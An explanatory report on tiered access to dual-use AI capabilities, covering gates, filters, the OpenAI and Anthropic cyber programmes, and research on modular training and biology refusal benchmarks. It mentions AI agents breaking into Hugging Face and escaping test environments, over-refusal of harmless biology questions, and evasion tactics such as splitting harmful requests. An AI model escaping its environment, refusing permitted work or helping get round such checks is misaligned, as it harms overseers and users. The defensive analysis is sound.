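# Tiered access to risky AI capabilities, and what it shows about intent

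## What tiered access is and whose intent is in question

Tiered access means giving users different capabilities of the same AI service according to payment, identity or trust. A gate is the condition a user must meet to reach a higher tier, and the provider is the company that runs the service and sets the gate. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put their models' strongest hacking skills behind gates, and Elon Musk's company xAI did the same with the image editing of its chatbot Grok.

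To check that a repair works, a security tester often needs a proof of concept, a small program that shows an attacker could use a known flaw. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates what happens when a user requests one for a published flaw in a web framework. A user with an ordinary account gets either a notice that the chat may be a cybersecurity risk, with a link to an approval programme, or a refusal with an offer of safer help. A tester vetted by OpenAI gets the working exploit, a vulnerable practice server and a page of instructions. If the tester then asks the model to try the exploit on a live machine, it refuses. Only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group under stronger verification, builds that attack.

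On 9 January 2026, a Reuters reporter asked Grok, on the social network X, to edit a photograph of himself so that he appeared in a bikini. Such requests had become common that week, and people were using the tool on pictures of women and children, often without consent. Grok did not make the picture and replied that the tool was available only to paying subscribers, as Sriram and Jourdan reported in *Musk’s AI bot Grok limits image generation on X to paid users* (2026). The separate Grok app still made images without a subscription. The reporter was turned down even though he had consented to the edit of his own photograph, while a subscriber who asked for the same edit to a stranger's photograph would have met the condition.

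The capability OpenAI restricts is dual-use, meaning it can serve both protective and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) makes the usual point that what helps a security team find and fix a flaw can also help an attacker exploit it, so the company's generally available models block most cyber work. Photo editing fits the definition less well. The tool has plenty of innocent uses, but no vetted profession needs to undress strangers in photos, and tiered access makes most sense when some users have a good reason to do the dangerous thing.

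The wording of a request for a dual-use capability may not reveal the user's intent. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask this, and so might someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system. A provider that judges requests by content alone will refuse some legitimate users and help some malicious ones. Attackers can exploit this by splitting a plainly harmful request into a series of mundane ones.

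Without tiers, a provider has to release a capability to everybody or withhold it from everybody. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) says the cleanest way to avoid this choice is to train a separate model for each group of users, but rejects this because training so many frontier models is too expensive. Providers have mostly kept one model and varied the systems around it.

Providers can restrict access only while they keep control of the model. An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run outside the provider's control, so the provider can't limit who uses it or revoke access later. The alternative is structured access, in which people use a model through a controlled service without receiving the model itself. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that the most capable systems should be available only this way, with identity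 checks, logging and revocation, so that every use can be traced to an accountable party.

Open-weight models also weaken other companies' access controls. When OpenAI started its first security tier in February 2026, it wrote in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be broadly available. Someone OpenAI turns away may then use one of those models. This is called displacement, where harm moves to another tool or account when one route closes.

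### Three kinds of gate

A payment gate requires users to subscribe, which gives the provider a record as well as money. *X limits Grok image editing, generation to paying users* (Figueiredo, 2026) noted that the new limit confined the feature to people who had given full account and payment details. In theory, a card on file makes it easier to identify someone who misuses the tool, but in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026), the deepfake specialist Henry Ajder said that people can easily give false information and use temporary payment methods. Even an accurate payment record doesn't show what the subscriber wants the tool for.

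An identity gate requires proof that the user is a particular person or firm. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical, government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who verifies for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds the images. Its system converts the selfie into a template of the face's geometry and compares it with the ID, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. Anthropic can access the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, and promises to use them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations. The check ties an account to a real person much more firmly than a card number does, but neither shows what that person intends to do.

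To pass a trust gate, applicants must give their role and their reason for seeking access, as well as their name. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, the application form for the company's security programme, requires identification and information about the applicant's professional use. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives more detail on the tier that permits exploit development. A testing firm might cite a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's in-house team must confirm, among other things, that someone with authority over the target system approves each test in advance.

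The record that a trust gate creates keeps growing after admission. Anthropic requires members of its programme, with some exemptions, to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. OpenAI lists logging, monitoring and defined testing scopes among the possible safeguards for partner firms that use its advanced cyber models on customers' behalf. Applying can feel easy. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes getting an error message from Claude instead of an answer, following the link to the application form, and being approved for "dual-use cybersecurity activities" a few days later.

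Providers often stack these gates. An individual who wants OpenAI's lower security tier needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key that makes the account harder to steal. OpenAI may still refuse access, and its help page states that a purchase alone does not guarantee it. A know-your-customer (KYC) check, a practice taken from banking, covers both identity and trust because it establishes who a customer is and what they will do with a service. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) treats these checks as one scale, from basic registration to full KYC validation.

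### Filters around the model and refusals by the model

Two mechanisms can stop a user from getting an answer, and a tier may relax one but not the other. System-level safeguards are filters, separate from the model, that screen requests and answers. A model refusal occurs when the model itself declines a request because of how its developer trained it. In OpenAI's demonstration, the notice about cybersecurity risk came from a filter and the offer of safer help came from the model. Providers do not always use distinct terms for the two mechanisms. OpenAI's post, for example, also includes the term "classifier-based refusals". A classifier is an AI system that sorts requests into permitted and suspect.

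In June 2026, Anthropic released one underlying model under two names, as two access tiers that differed only in their filters. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had classifiers that stopped it from answering requests about cybersecurity and most of biology and chemistry, and passed those requests to an older, weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of defenders and infrastructure companies, was the same model with the cyber filters lifted.

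OpenAI's tiers differ in how the model is trained as well as in how it is filtered. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) introduced two of them in August. Daybreak Blue removed the filters from the general model GPT‑5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red added GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less often and to perform better at certain security tasks. OpenAI measured what share of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login, each model would complete. Sol completed 1.5% with its filters and 2.0% without them, while GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0%.

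Removing the filters therefore made almost no difference on requests like these, because the model itself still refused them. The test was OpenAI's own and covered high-risk security work. Blue was more useful for ordinary defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response, which the filters could block by mistake. Its scope has also changed since August. With the newer GPT‑6.2 Astra, Blue users get the same standard safeguards as everyone else, and only approved Red users get fewer refusals. What a tier releases depends on which mechanism it relaxes and on which model.

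### The user's intent and the provider's

Arguments about tiered access concern the intent of two parties. The user's intent is what they mean to do with the answer, and the gate is an attempt to estimate it. OpenAI's February announcement gave the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user could be patching the code responsibly or preparing to break into a system. By April the company had concluded that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model, and its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) called for stronger verification and "clearer signals of intent".

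Wybitul looks outside the conversation for those signals because, although a model can guess at a purpose from the chat, the user wrote the chat, and an adversary can make up whatever background story works. Passports and professional certificates are harder to fabricate, but they are better evidence of who someone is than of what they plan to do. A certified tester can still attack a system without its owner's permission, so approval is only a judgement that the applicant will probably behave. OpenAI's rules allow for this by defining cyber abuse to include dual-use work that someone carries out with malicious intent or without authorisation, and the rule binds approved users too.

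The provider's intent is what the company meant by offering a capability on the terms it did. Application forms don't measure this, so officials, plaintiffs and journalists infer it from the company's conduct, including how it restricts access. When X limited Grok's image tool to subscribers, the British prime minister's spokesperson said the change had turned the making of unlawful images into "a premium service", a remark about the company's intent as much as the limit's effectiveness.

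Outsiders also infer intent from missing safeguards. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies over Grok, and Virginia's attorney general alleged that "weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature" (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). SpaceXSI, SpaceX's AI subsidiary and one of the defendants, blamed "bad actors" and said it had acted promptly to tighten its protections. Part of this dispute can be described with two legal terms. Someone has actual knowledge of a fact when they are aware of it, and constructive knowledge when the law treats them as aware of it because a reasonable person would have been.

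The two intents raise a puzzle. A provider that limits access to a dangerous capability is taking a precaution, but it may also be admitting that the danger exists, since a company has little reason to demand passports and professional references for a feature it believes harmless. The companies running the security programmes have made this admission in writing. Anthropic said its Mythos-class models "present significant risks", and OpenAI concedes in its application form that its checks will not prevent all misuse. Journalists have read the restrictions in the same way. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) remarked that Anthropic had released a public version less than three months after thinking the model too disruptive for more than a handful of organisations.

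Charging for a feature is a weaker admission that it is risky, since companies charge for harmless features all the time. Outsiders would have learned little if X had required a subscription from the start. The Grok paywall looked like an admission because it came after a week of public outrage and because subscribers kept the tool.

Whether any of this should count against a provider depends on two questions. The first is whether tiers reduce harm or only shift responsibility for it. OpenAI makes approved users responsible for staying within the scope of their approval. Ashley St. Clair, whose photographs Grok users had altered, told Nolan that the paywall left it to victims to report offenders and to the police to track them down. The second is whether a gate proves that the provider knew of a danger, meant to contain it, or meant to keep selling the capability regardless.

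## The research on structured access

Researchers described tiered access to AI several years before the security programmes of 2026. Most of their work consists of design proposals and arguments. Two papers from 2026 report experiments, one on removing knowledge of particular subjects from a model and the other on which biology questions models refuse. Neither tested whether checking users keeps the wrong people out.

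### From GPT-2 to a controlled service

In 2019 OpenAI trained its text generator GPT-2 in several sizes and at first released only the smaller ones, which it thought would write less convincing fake news. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) counts this as selective disclosure, in which a developer publishes some information and withholds the rest. It was a crude safeguard because the smaller models were worse at everything, not only at fake news, and OpenAI could not control what people did with the files.

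In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved users send requests through a web page or an application programming interface (API), a channel that lets other software use the model. OpenAI generally allowed uses such as pulling keywords out of a text, banned spam, and decided case by case whether to allow social media posts. Every request passed through its servers, so it could watch for violations and block the people responsible. Shevlane treats this as an early example of structured access, but notes that OpenAI also had commercial reasons for it.

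The argument for offering a model as a service, instead of publishing it, is that people can use the model without getting a copy, so the provider can allow some uses and block others. Publishing only part of the information doesn't have the same effect, because any amount that is enough for the good uses is also enough for the bad ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies they feared would be offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could then either get no text at all or find a substitute for the code online and use the model without restriction.

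Shevlane divides a service's controls into two groups. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. A developer can build them into the model or into the process for granting access. To prevent medical diagnosis, for example, it could remove medicine from the training data or turn away users who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining or copying the model to get around the use controls. A developer mostly gives up both kinds of control when it publishes its model.

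The developers of Evo 2, an openly released model of DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that other researchers then retrained the model on 110 such viruses, and it gained a modest ability to identify variants of the COVID-19 virus that evade immunity.

Shevlane had already suggested tiers for different types of user, with quotas on how often each could query a model. By 2025, lists of safeguards routinely included tiered access. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes it and gives the example of university virologists, who might benefit from a model too dangerous for everyone else.

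### Matching content to credentials

In May 2025, Wybitul turned this general idea into a procedure. Before launch, the provider and experts in each field would sort sensitive knowledge into content categories and rate their risk. For work with a dangerous pathogen, for instance, the categories might be obtaining, growing and purifying it, and operating specialised equipment. The experts would judge how often each piece of knowledge serves harmless and harmful ends, and the provider would decide what check, if any, each category requires. In Wybitul's example, basic biology requires no check, protocols for the gene-editing technique CRISPR require an ID, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. The system would refuse ambiguous requests by default and answer them once the user is verified.

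Suppose an unverified user asks Wybitul's question about antibodies and viral surface proteins. In the most ambitious version of the scheme, this happens:

1. The model begins to answer, because its training has made it helpful.
2. To continue, it activates a virology expert module, a small part of the network that holds its specialised knowledge of the subject.
3. A separate mechanism detects the activation and looks up the user's permissions in the company's database.
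4. It finds no permission for virology and stops the answer. Had the user held the certificate, the model would have carried on.

This design is attractive because an attacker who kept the module from activating would also lose the knowledge inside it. An ordinary filter is often a weaker model than the one it guards, so an attacker can disguise a request in a way that the filter misses but the model understands. Wybitul acknowledges that the method is entirely theoretical and suggests adapting existing filters to look up a user's credentials as the practical alternative. When such a filter is unsure, the provider could log the exchange and review the answer before releasing it, instead of refusing outright.

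Wybitul estimates that a basic identity check has a one-time cost of under $2 per user, although the cited price for Stripe Identity, one of the suggested services, starts at $2. The estimate covers only the moderate-risk categories, where the check mainly leaves a record for investigators and deters misuse. For the high-risk categories, the scheme relies on certificates from governments and other bodies, and the estimate excludes the cost of obtaining and verifying them.

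A year later, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* built and tested something close to the expert modules. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from all the virology training text, while the shared part of the network learns from only some of it. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the module, which the provider can switch off.

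To measure what ability remained after a module was switched off, the experiments compared the model with an ordinary one trained on everything. A score of 0.6 on a subject means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60% of its training. In a first test, on children's stories sorted by topic, topics left on scored 0.95 on average. One topic that was switched off scored 0.61, compared with 0.65 for a model trained without stories on that topic. Even that model scores above zero because much of predicting a story depends on general English.

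The more realistic test used models with 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. GRAM roughly matched five separately trained models with a fifth of the training compute. When only half the training text carried a subject label, GRAM did better than separate training, and switched-off subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under separate training. This matters because a provider can't expect to label everything correctly. Brief retraining on the missing subject restored little of it under GRAM, but mostly reversed a method that tries to erase knowledge after training.

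These results support the part of Wybitul's scheme that requires separable knowledge. They don't test the permission check, because under GRAM the provider chooses the modules for each deployment in advance and the model never calls one mid-answer. The largest model tested had 5 billion parameters, far below frontier scale. It is also unknown whether the separation lasts through the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Subjects that overlap heavily may not separate at all, which may be the harder problem for biology, where vaccine research and virus design draw on much of the same knowledge.

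A month before Wybitul, Google DeepMind had outlined both ways of using such a split in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). In the first, everyone uses the full model, and a permission check triggers when someone tries to use a dual-use capability. In the second, most people use a version without the capability, and approved users reach the full version through a separate, secured connection. The first lets more people use the stronger model, but the second keeps the capability away from anyone who could get around a permission check.

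Shah and colleagues' plan pays more attention than Wybitul's to what happens after approval. Applicants would submit a statement of intended use, as scientists at many institutions submit protocols for dual-use research, and the provider would check over time whether their requests match that statement. Warning signs borrowed from banking include a sudden jump in activity, a change in who owns the account, and connections from sanctioned countries. Shah and colleagues would also penalise attempts to evade monitoring. They point to American banking law, which made it a crime to split up transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting threshold. The same reasoning could apply to a user who splits a harmful request into mundane ones, though proving the purpose of a series of questions would probably be harder than adding up deposits. The paper describes access control in AI as an emerging area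 and reports no trial of these measures.

### Giving defenders more than attackers

Differential access is a strategy for making AI's hacking skills more useful to defenders than to attackers. Under the schemes above, providers decide whether a user is safe to admit. Under differential access, they also consider who would do the most good with the capability and whether those users need help to use it. They do this because restricting access creates a security risk of its own. Attackers may steal a model, build one, or use an open-weight model slightly behind the frontier. If defenders have nothing comparable, the result is an "offensive overhang", a period in which attack has outpaced defence.

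The strategy offers three approaches, which a provider can mix.

| Approach | Suited to | Who gets access | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promote Access | Lower-risk capabilities | Everyone, or chosen defenders with extra help | Early access for start-ups that build security tools for energy companies | Little oversight of misuse |
| Manage Access | Medium-risk capabilities, and some higher-risk ones | Vetted users, often in tiers | Verified researchers may request proof-of-concept exploits, with extra logging | Heavy administration |
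| Deny by Default | The highest-risk capabilities | A handful of defenders | The operator runs the model itself and stages simulated state-grade attacks for important companies | Most defenders go without |

To choose among them, a provider first rates the model's skill from 0 (none) to 6 (a well-resourced state). The overall rating is the highest score in any area, so a model at level 2 in one skill and level 5 in another counts as a 5. Providers use skill as a proxy for risk because estimating the real risk would require detailed studies of how attackers and defenders would each use the model, and few exist. This proxy may be misleading when attackers already have the same skill from another source, since restricting the model then hinders mainly defenders.

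The provider also sets a goal and rates possible defenders against it. A goal of finding flaws in code that is already in use narrows the list to independent researchers and the organisations that audit such code, while "fewer flaws in open-source software" is too vague to narrow it. The provider then rates each candidate on maturity, which is how securely and competently the candidate could use the tool, and criticality, which is how much depends on the candidate. Apple rates highly on both. Many power grid operators are critical but short of expertise, so access alone would do little for them, and the provider might do better to equip the security firms they hire. Skilled independent researchers are less critical, but their work can protect everyone who uses the software they examine.

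In one sample set of tiers, major software makers would get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller trusted firms and researchers could develop proof-of-concept exploits but not a detailed plan for attacking a named target, and everyone else would get the standard safeguards. OpenAI's security tiers in 2026 similarly distinguished between a working exploit and an attack on a live machine. None of these tiers came with a trial to test them. The case for differential access rests on reasoning about incentives and timing, and its example schemes are illustrations.

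### A benchmark for tiers in biology

A provider that wants tiers in biology has to decide which questions belong in which tier. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, offer a way to sort them. Their benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote its 542 questions and sorted them into three sets:

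- **Catastrophe Avoidance** (249 questions) covers a narrow band of the most dangerous knowledge, such as how to obtain live high-risk pathogens. Developers should remove it from training data, and models should refuse it to everyone except vetted safety testers.
- **Biomedical DURC** (149 questions; the initials stand for "dual-use research of concern") covers subjects such as detailed virus engineering methods. Models should refuse these to the general public and answer verified scientists who work under institutional oversight.
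- **Related Biology** (144 questions) covers harmless biology, including general questions about alarming subjects. Models should always answer.

An extra label marks questions about pathogens and toxins that governments already regulate, so that a provider could withhold those even from verified scientists.

Between April and July 2026, the team put every question to 52 models from ten developers, ten times each. Three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer contained the substance of what the question asked for. On the two restricted sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered over 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were concentrated in harmless questions on risky subjects.

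Tiered access can't fix those mistakes. A tier for verified scientists could reopen the virus engineering questions, but the harmless questions, by the benchmark's own standard, should need no credential. Asking a student to verify before getting an answer would only hide the error. Stricter refusals don't have to cause this error, however. When the team retested Gemini 3.1 Pro in July, its refusal rate on the restricted sets had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, and it answered almost as many harmless questions as before.

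The retest also showed that refusal rates can change within weeks. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% and Grok 4.20's from 80.2% to 68.0%, while Claude Opus 4.8's stayed at about 95%. A provider that builds a tier on top of its model's ordinary refusals would have to keep measuring them, because the difference between the public and verified tiers could shrink or grow even if the admission rules stayed the same. Nearly all the models failed to reliably refuse questions on one subject in the most dangerous set, which Marshall and colleagues do not identify, and most answered every question on it.

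BioTIER gave models no information about who was asking and always counted refusing a virus engineering question as correct. The scores therefore provide a baseline for a tier but don't measure how well one would work. They also record only whether a model gave an answer, not whether the answer was accurate or useful to an attacker. The team didn't test jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) or conversations of more than one turn.

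Marshall and colleagues name several obstacles to opening the middle set to verified researchers. Scientists might share their credentials, and impostors might fake them. Institutions differ in how they oversee research and how much they can monitor. Verifying someone's intent is harder than verifying their identity. Other fields already verify users through their institutions, but nobody has deployed this systematically for AI and biosecurity. Chan and colleagues add that insiders, who already have legitimate access, can bypass verification.

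### Objections and replies

Overblocking is the most immediate worry, since a scheme that refuses ambiguous requests by default will stop many honest people. Wybitul replies that a provider can ask for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, which gives legitimate users a new option and takes nothing away. This works if the aim is to reduce needless refusals. But to stop attackers from assembling a harmful answer out of mundane questions, the provider has to require verification for some content that is now freely available, and Wybitul accepts that this would burden honest users.

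Wybitul estimates how many requests would be affected by a deliberately crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. A keyword search of topics in a million Claude conversations suggested that it would affect 0.85% of requests, while an existing set of filters wrongly refused about 0.5%. The average user would rarely be affected, but the burden would fall almost entirely on people who work in biology. The conversations came from free and Pro accounts, so the figure may not reflect use in laboratories that access the model in other ways. For scientists who can get the credential, verifying once and then working freely would still be less of a nuisance than repeated refusals.

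Scientists in some countries can't get an equivalent certificate because their governments don't issue one. Wybitul suggests that providers work with regional authorities and approve people by hand in the meantime. That would help individuals, but the provider's staff would have less evidence for judging applicants than a certificate would give them. Differential access raises a similar concern about wealth, since large firms can more easily show that they are mature and important. It proposes favouring suppliers whose work protects many smaller organisations. A water utility may benefit indirectly, but a capable researcher without an institution may still be left out.

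Linking real names to sensitive questions also creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. To address this, Wybitul proposes a clear privacy policy and tools for studying usage without exposing individual conversations. These tools are better for tracking broad trends than for investigating a particular suspect, and such investigations are one reason to record identities.

The broadest objection is that structured access gives AI companies power over who may do what research, while they also profit from selling access. Shevlane replies that companies could enforce the rules without setting them, as shops check the age of people buying alcohol but governments set the age limit. An independent body could set standards, or a shared platform could host models from many developers and employ experts to decide who may use which capability. Shevlane also disputes that open release spreads power. It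 gives each person the freedom to use a model but no say in how others use it. The people who gain most may be those who already have authority, just as the police would still make the arrests if handcuffs became widely available.

The reply about outside rules depends on someone writing those rules. In the 2026 security programmes, OpenAI and Anthropic set their own admission criteria and judged the applications themselves. Shevlane suggests that researchers who want to study a closed model could send the developer a tool for analysing the model's inner workings, and the developer would run it and return the results. This has a similar weakness, because the developer could decline to run a critic's tool unless a government required it to, as Shevlane also proposes.

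## How a trust tier works inside Claude and ChatGPT

Wybitul proposes that a service check a user's permissions whenever a request involves a sensitive subject. OpenAI and Anthropic now do something similar for security work, and their help pages describe enough of the settings to compare how each tier handles the same request.

### One request, tier by tier

Suppose a tester at a software company wants a working exploit for a flaw on the company's own test server. The tester types the same request every time, and only the account's approval changes. The service handles the request in roughly three steps:

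1. It identifies the account and the approval attached to it.
2. Filters screen the request, unless the approval has lifted or loosened them.
3. If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses.

Even if the tester has no approval, Claude will help review code, patch known flaws and look for new ones in the company's own source code. Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt work beyond that, such as confirming that an exploit works, so they would probably block this request. Defense Access, the lowest of Anthropic's three approved tiers, covers checking whether a reported flaw is real but not writing exploits, which Red Team Access covers. Specialized Access would help only if the server ran something like a power grid.

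An ordinary OpenAI account faces both the filters and the model's own refusals. As of August 2026, Daybreak Blue accounts did not face the filters, but the general model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, might still refuse a request. A tester with Daybreak Red could send that request to GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to accept such work.

Approval applies to an account rather than a person. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (September 2026), an email to a successful applicant, stated that Claude would no longer block dual-use security work by default for one organisation ID. The team would have to apply separately for any other organisation it used. A vetted tester who logs in with a personal account therefore faces the same default blocks as the public.

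Approval may also have no effect until someone turns the access on. On Claude's Enterprise plan and its developer console, an administrator has to assign the programme to particular roles or workspaces, while the smaller paid plans apply it automatically. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default. An administrator enables it for chosen people or projects, and someone working in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, must then also turn it on there before making the request. A developer who sends requests from other software has to specify both the access programme and the model, because OpenAI doesn't automatically move requests with Red permission to a Cyber model. A vetted tester who misses one of these steps gets the same refusals as everyone else. But the steps also make the extra permission less likely to end up by accident in a company's customer service chatbot, where OpenAI forbids it.

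### What Blue and Red change

When OpenAI introduced the two tiers in August 2026, it recommended Blue to most defenders and kept Red for advanced work such as developing exploits. OpenAI's completion rates for advanced requests come from an internal test that also included the older GPT‑5.5‑Cyber.

| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Ordinary account, filters on | 1.5% |
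| GPT‑5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue, filters removed | 2.0% |
| GPT‑5.5‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue raised the rate by only one request in 200, because Sol itself refuses almost everything on this test. OpenAI says Sol still refuses some requests with the filters off, such as attacks on live production systems, even for testing. The filters may have caught most of the same requests, but removing them can't change the outcome when the model refuses anyway.

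Blue helps with work that the model is willing to do but the filters block by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. In one case, defenders were responding after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* (Poireault, 2026), Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio said that Hugging Face's responders couldn't use frontier models during the incident and that Blue fixed this gap. The completion rate doesn't measure this benefit because the test consists of advanced and mostly offensive requests.

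Nearly all of the increase came from training. Even within Red, the rate rose from 57.3% to 95.0% between one Cyber model and the next, after security researchers complained that the older model kept refusing their requests. Members of the tier could therefore do much more than before without passing any new check.

The completion rate measures how permissive a model is, so a model that writes a broken exploit has still completed the request. Penligent, a company that sells security testing software, separates four levels of evidence about a vulnerability and argues that the completion rate is mainly relevant to the lowest. The highest level requires showing that the flaw can do real damage despite a system's usual defences, which only penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission) can do.

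OpenAI's other tests also show that willingness is different from skill. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, where an agent has to turn known flaws into working attacks in a controlled environment. But Sol did better at finding flaws and writing them up, which OpenAI attributes to Cyber's reports sometimes being short and less detailed. Sol also led on ExploitBench, a harder exploit-writing test, with 300 turns per agent, though the gap narrowed at 600. Sol had refused nearly all the sensitive requests in the completion test, so a low completion rate doesn't show that a model is unable to attack.

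Harm depends on facts the test leaves out, such as who sent the request, whether they had permission to attack the target, and whether the attack worked. OpenAI wanted a rate of 95% for approved professionals, but the same rate would be alarming in a free chatbot. OpenAI placed both GPT‑5.6‑Cyber and Sol, the public model that refuses such requests, at the "High" level of hacking ability on its internal risk scale, below "Critical".

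### Newer models behind the same names

By the end of November 2026, Blue unlocked different things on different models. OpenAI's help page describes a loosened model as having "reduced refusals", a phrase that covers changes to both the filters and the model itself.

| Model | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5.6 Sol, GPT‑6 Sol, GPT‑6 Luna | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6 Astra, GPT‑6.1 Sol, GPT‑6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red | Reduced refusals |
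| GPT‑6.2 Astra, GPT‑6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT‑6 Cyber | No access | Reduced refusals, after a separate approval |

Newer models most likely get stricter treatment because they are better at hacking. Days before the August launch, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out Critical hacking ability in a coming model, which Axios identified as Astra. OpenAI has also closed Red to new individual applicants, although some individuals keep it as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue must now choose between an older model with fewer refusals and the newest one with the same safeguards as everyone else.

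GPT‑6 Cyber, released on 5 November, has its own access requirements within Red. OpenAI at first limited it to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands (Shao, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, 2026). An approved organisation must pass a check of its security setup. If it connects its own software to the model, the requests must come from network addresses registered in advance, so a stolen password alone would not be enough to use the model that way.

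OpenAI also changed its training goals. It had trained the earlier Cyber models mainly for skill and to remove refusals. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance*, reports that the company also trained it to be more cautious about the user's intent, after a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments. A model can agree to attack one machine but refuse to touch the one next to it. However, it has to rely on the user to say which machines are in scope unless the organisation enforces the limit itself.

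### The Cyber Verification Program since October 2026

Anthropic's programme began with a single level of access to its Opus and Sonnet models. Cycode, a security company that joined it, described two categories of blocked work: dual-use, which included exploiting vulnerabilities, and prohibited, which included writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk. Approval unlocked only the dual-use category. In October 2026 Anthropic divided the programme into three tiers and added Mythos, its strongest line of models for security work.

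| Tier | What it permits | Who may apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, writing rules that detect attacks, checking whether reported flaws are real | Organisations and individuals, on any paid plan or through the API | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, imitating a real adversary, building exploits and other attack tools | Organisations on the Enterprise plan or the API | Up to 75 |
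| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques | Organisations on the Enterprise plan or the API | Up to 25 |

Users on Claude's free plan can't join any tier, so access requires payment as well as trust. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access applications in two days and Red Team Access applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Organisations that ask for a higher tier can use a lower one they qualify for while they wait.

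The split made the programme stricter for some people. The September approval email listed basic penetration testing and red teaming (playing the attacker against an organisation that has agreed to it) among the work that approval allowed. Both now fall under Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. Bug bounty hunters, who report flaws to companies for a reward, and freelance penetration testers without a registered firm can get only Defense Access. Existing members keep their access to the models they already used, on the old terms.

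An applicant for Specialized Access, the top tier, has to show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what Red Team Access prevents it from doing. Anthropic reviews each case in depth with the US government. Running critical infrastructure doesn't qualify an organisation, and Anthropic expects most grid and water operators to need only Defense Access because they protect such systems and rarely attack them. Members of Project Glasswing, the invitation-only scheme that preceded the Mythos tiers, move into Specialized Access without reapproval for current models.

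The caps of 75 and 25 apply to a whole organisation. Administrators count towards them even if they do no testing, and an organisation may add only members of the team named in its application. An organisation that exceeds the cap in the developer console loses access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit, so administrators have a strong reason to remove people who have changed jobs. The cap limits how many people can misuse the tier, but not how much each person can do with it.

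In every tier, Anthropic prohibits:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system with traffic
- physical-world damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with stated malicious intent

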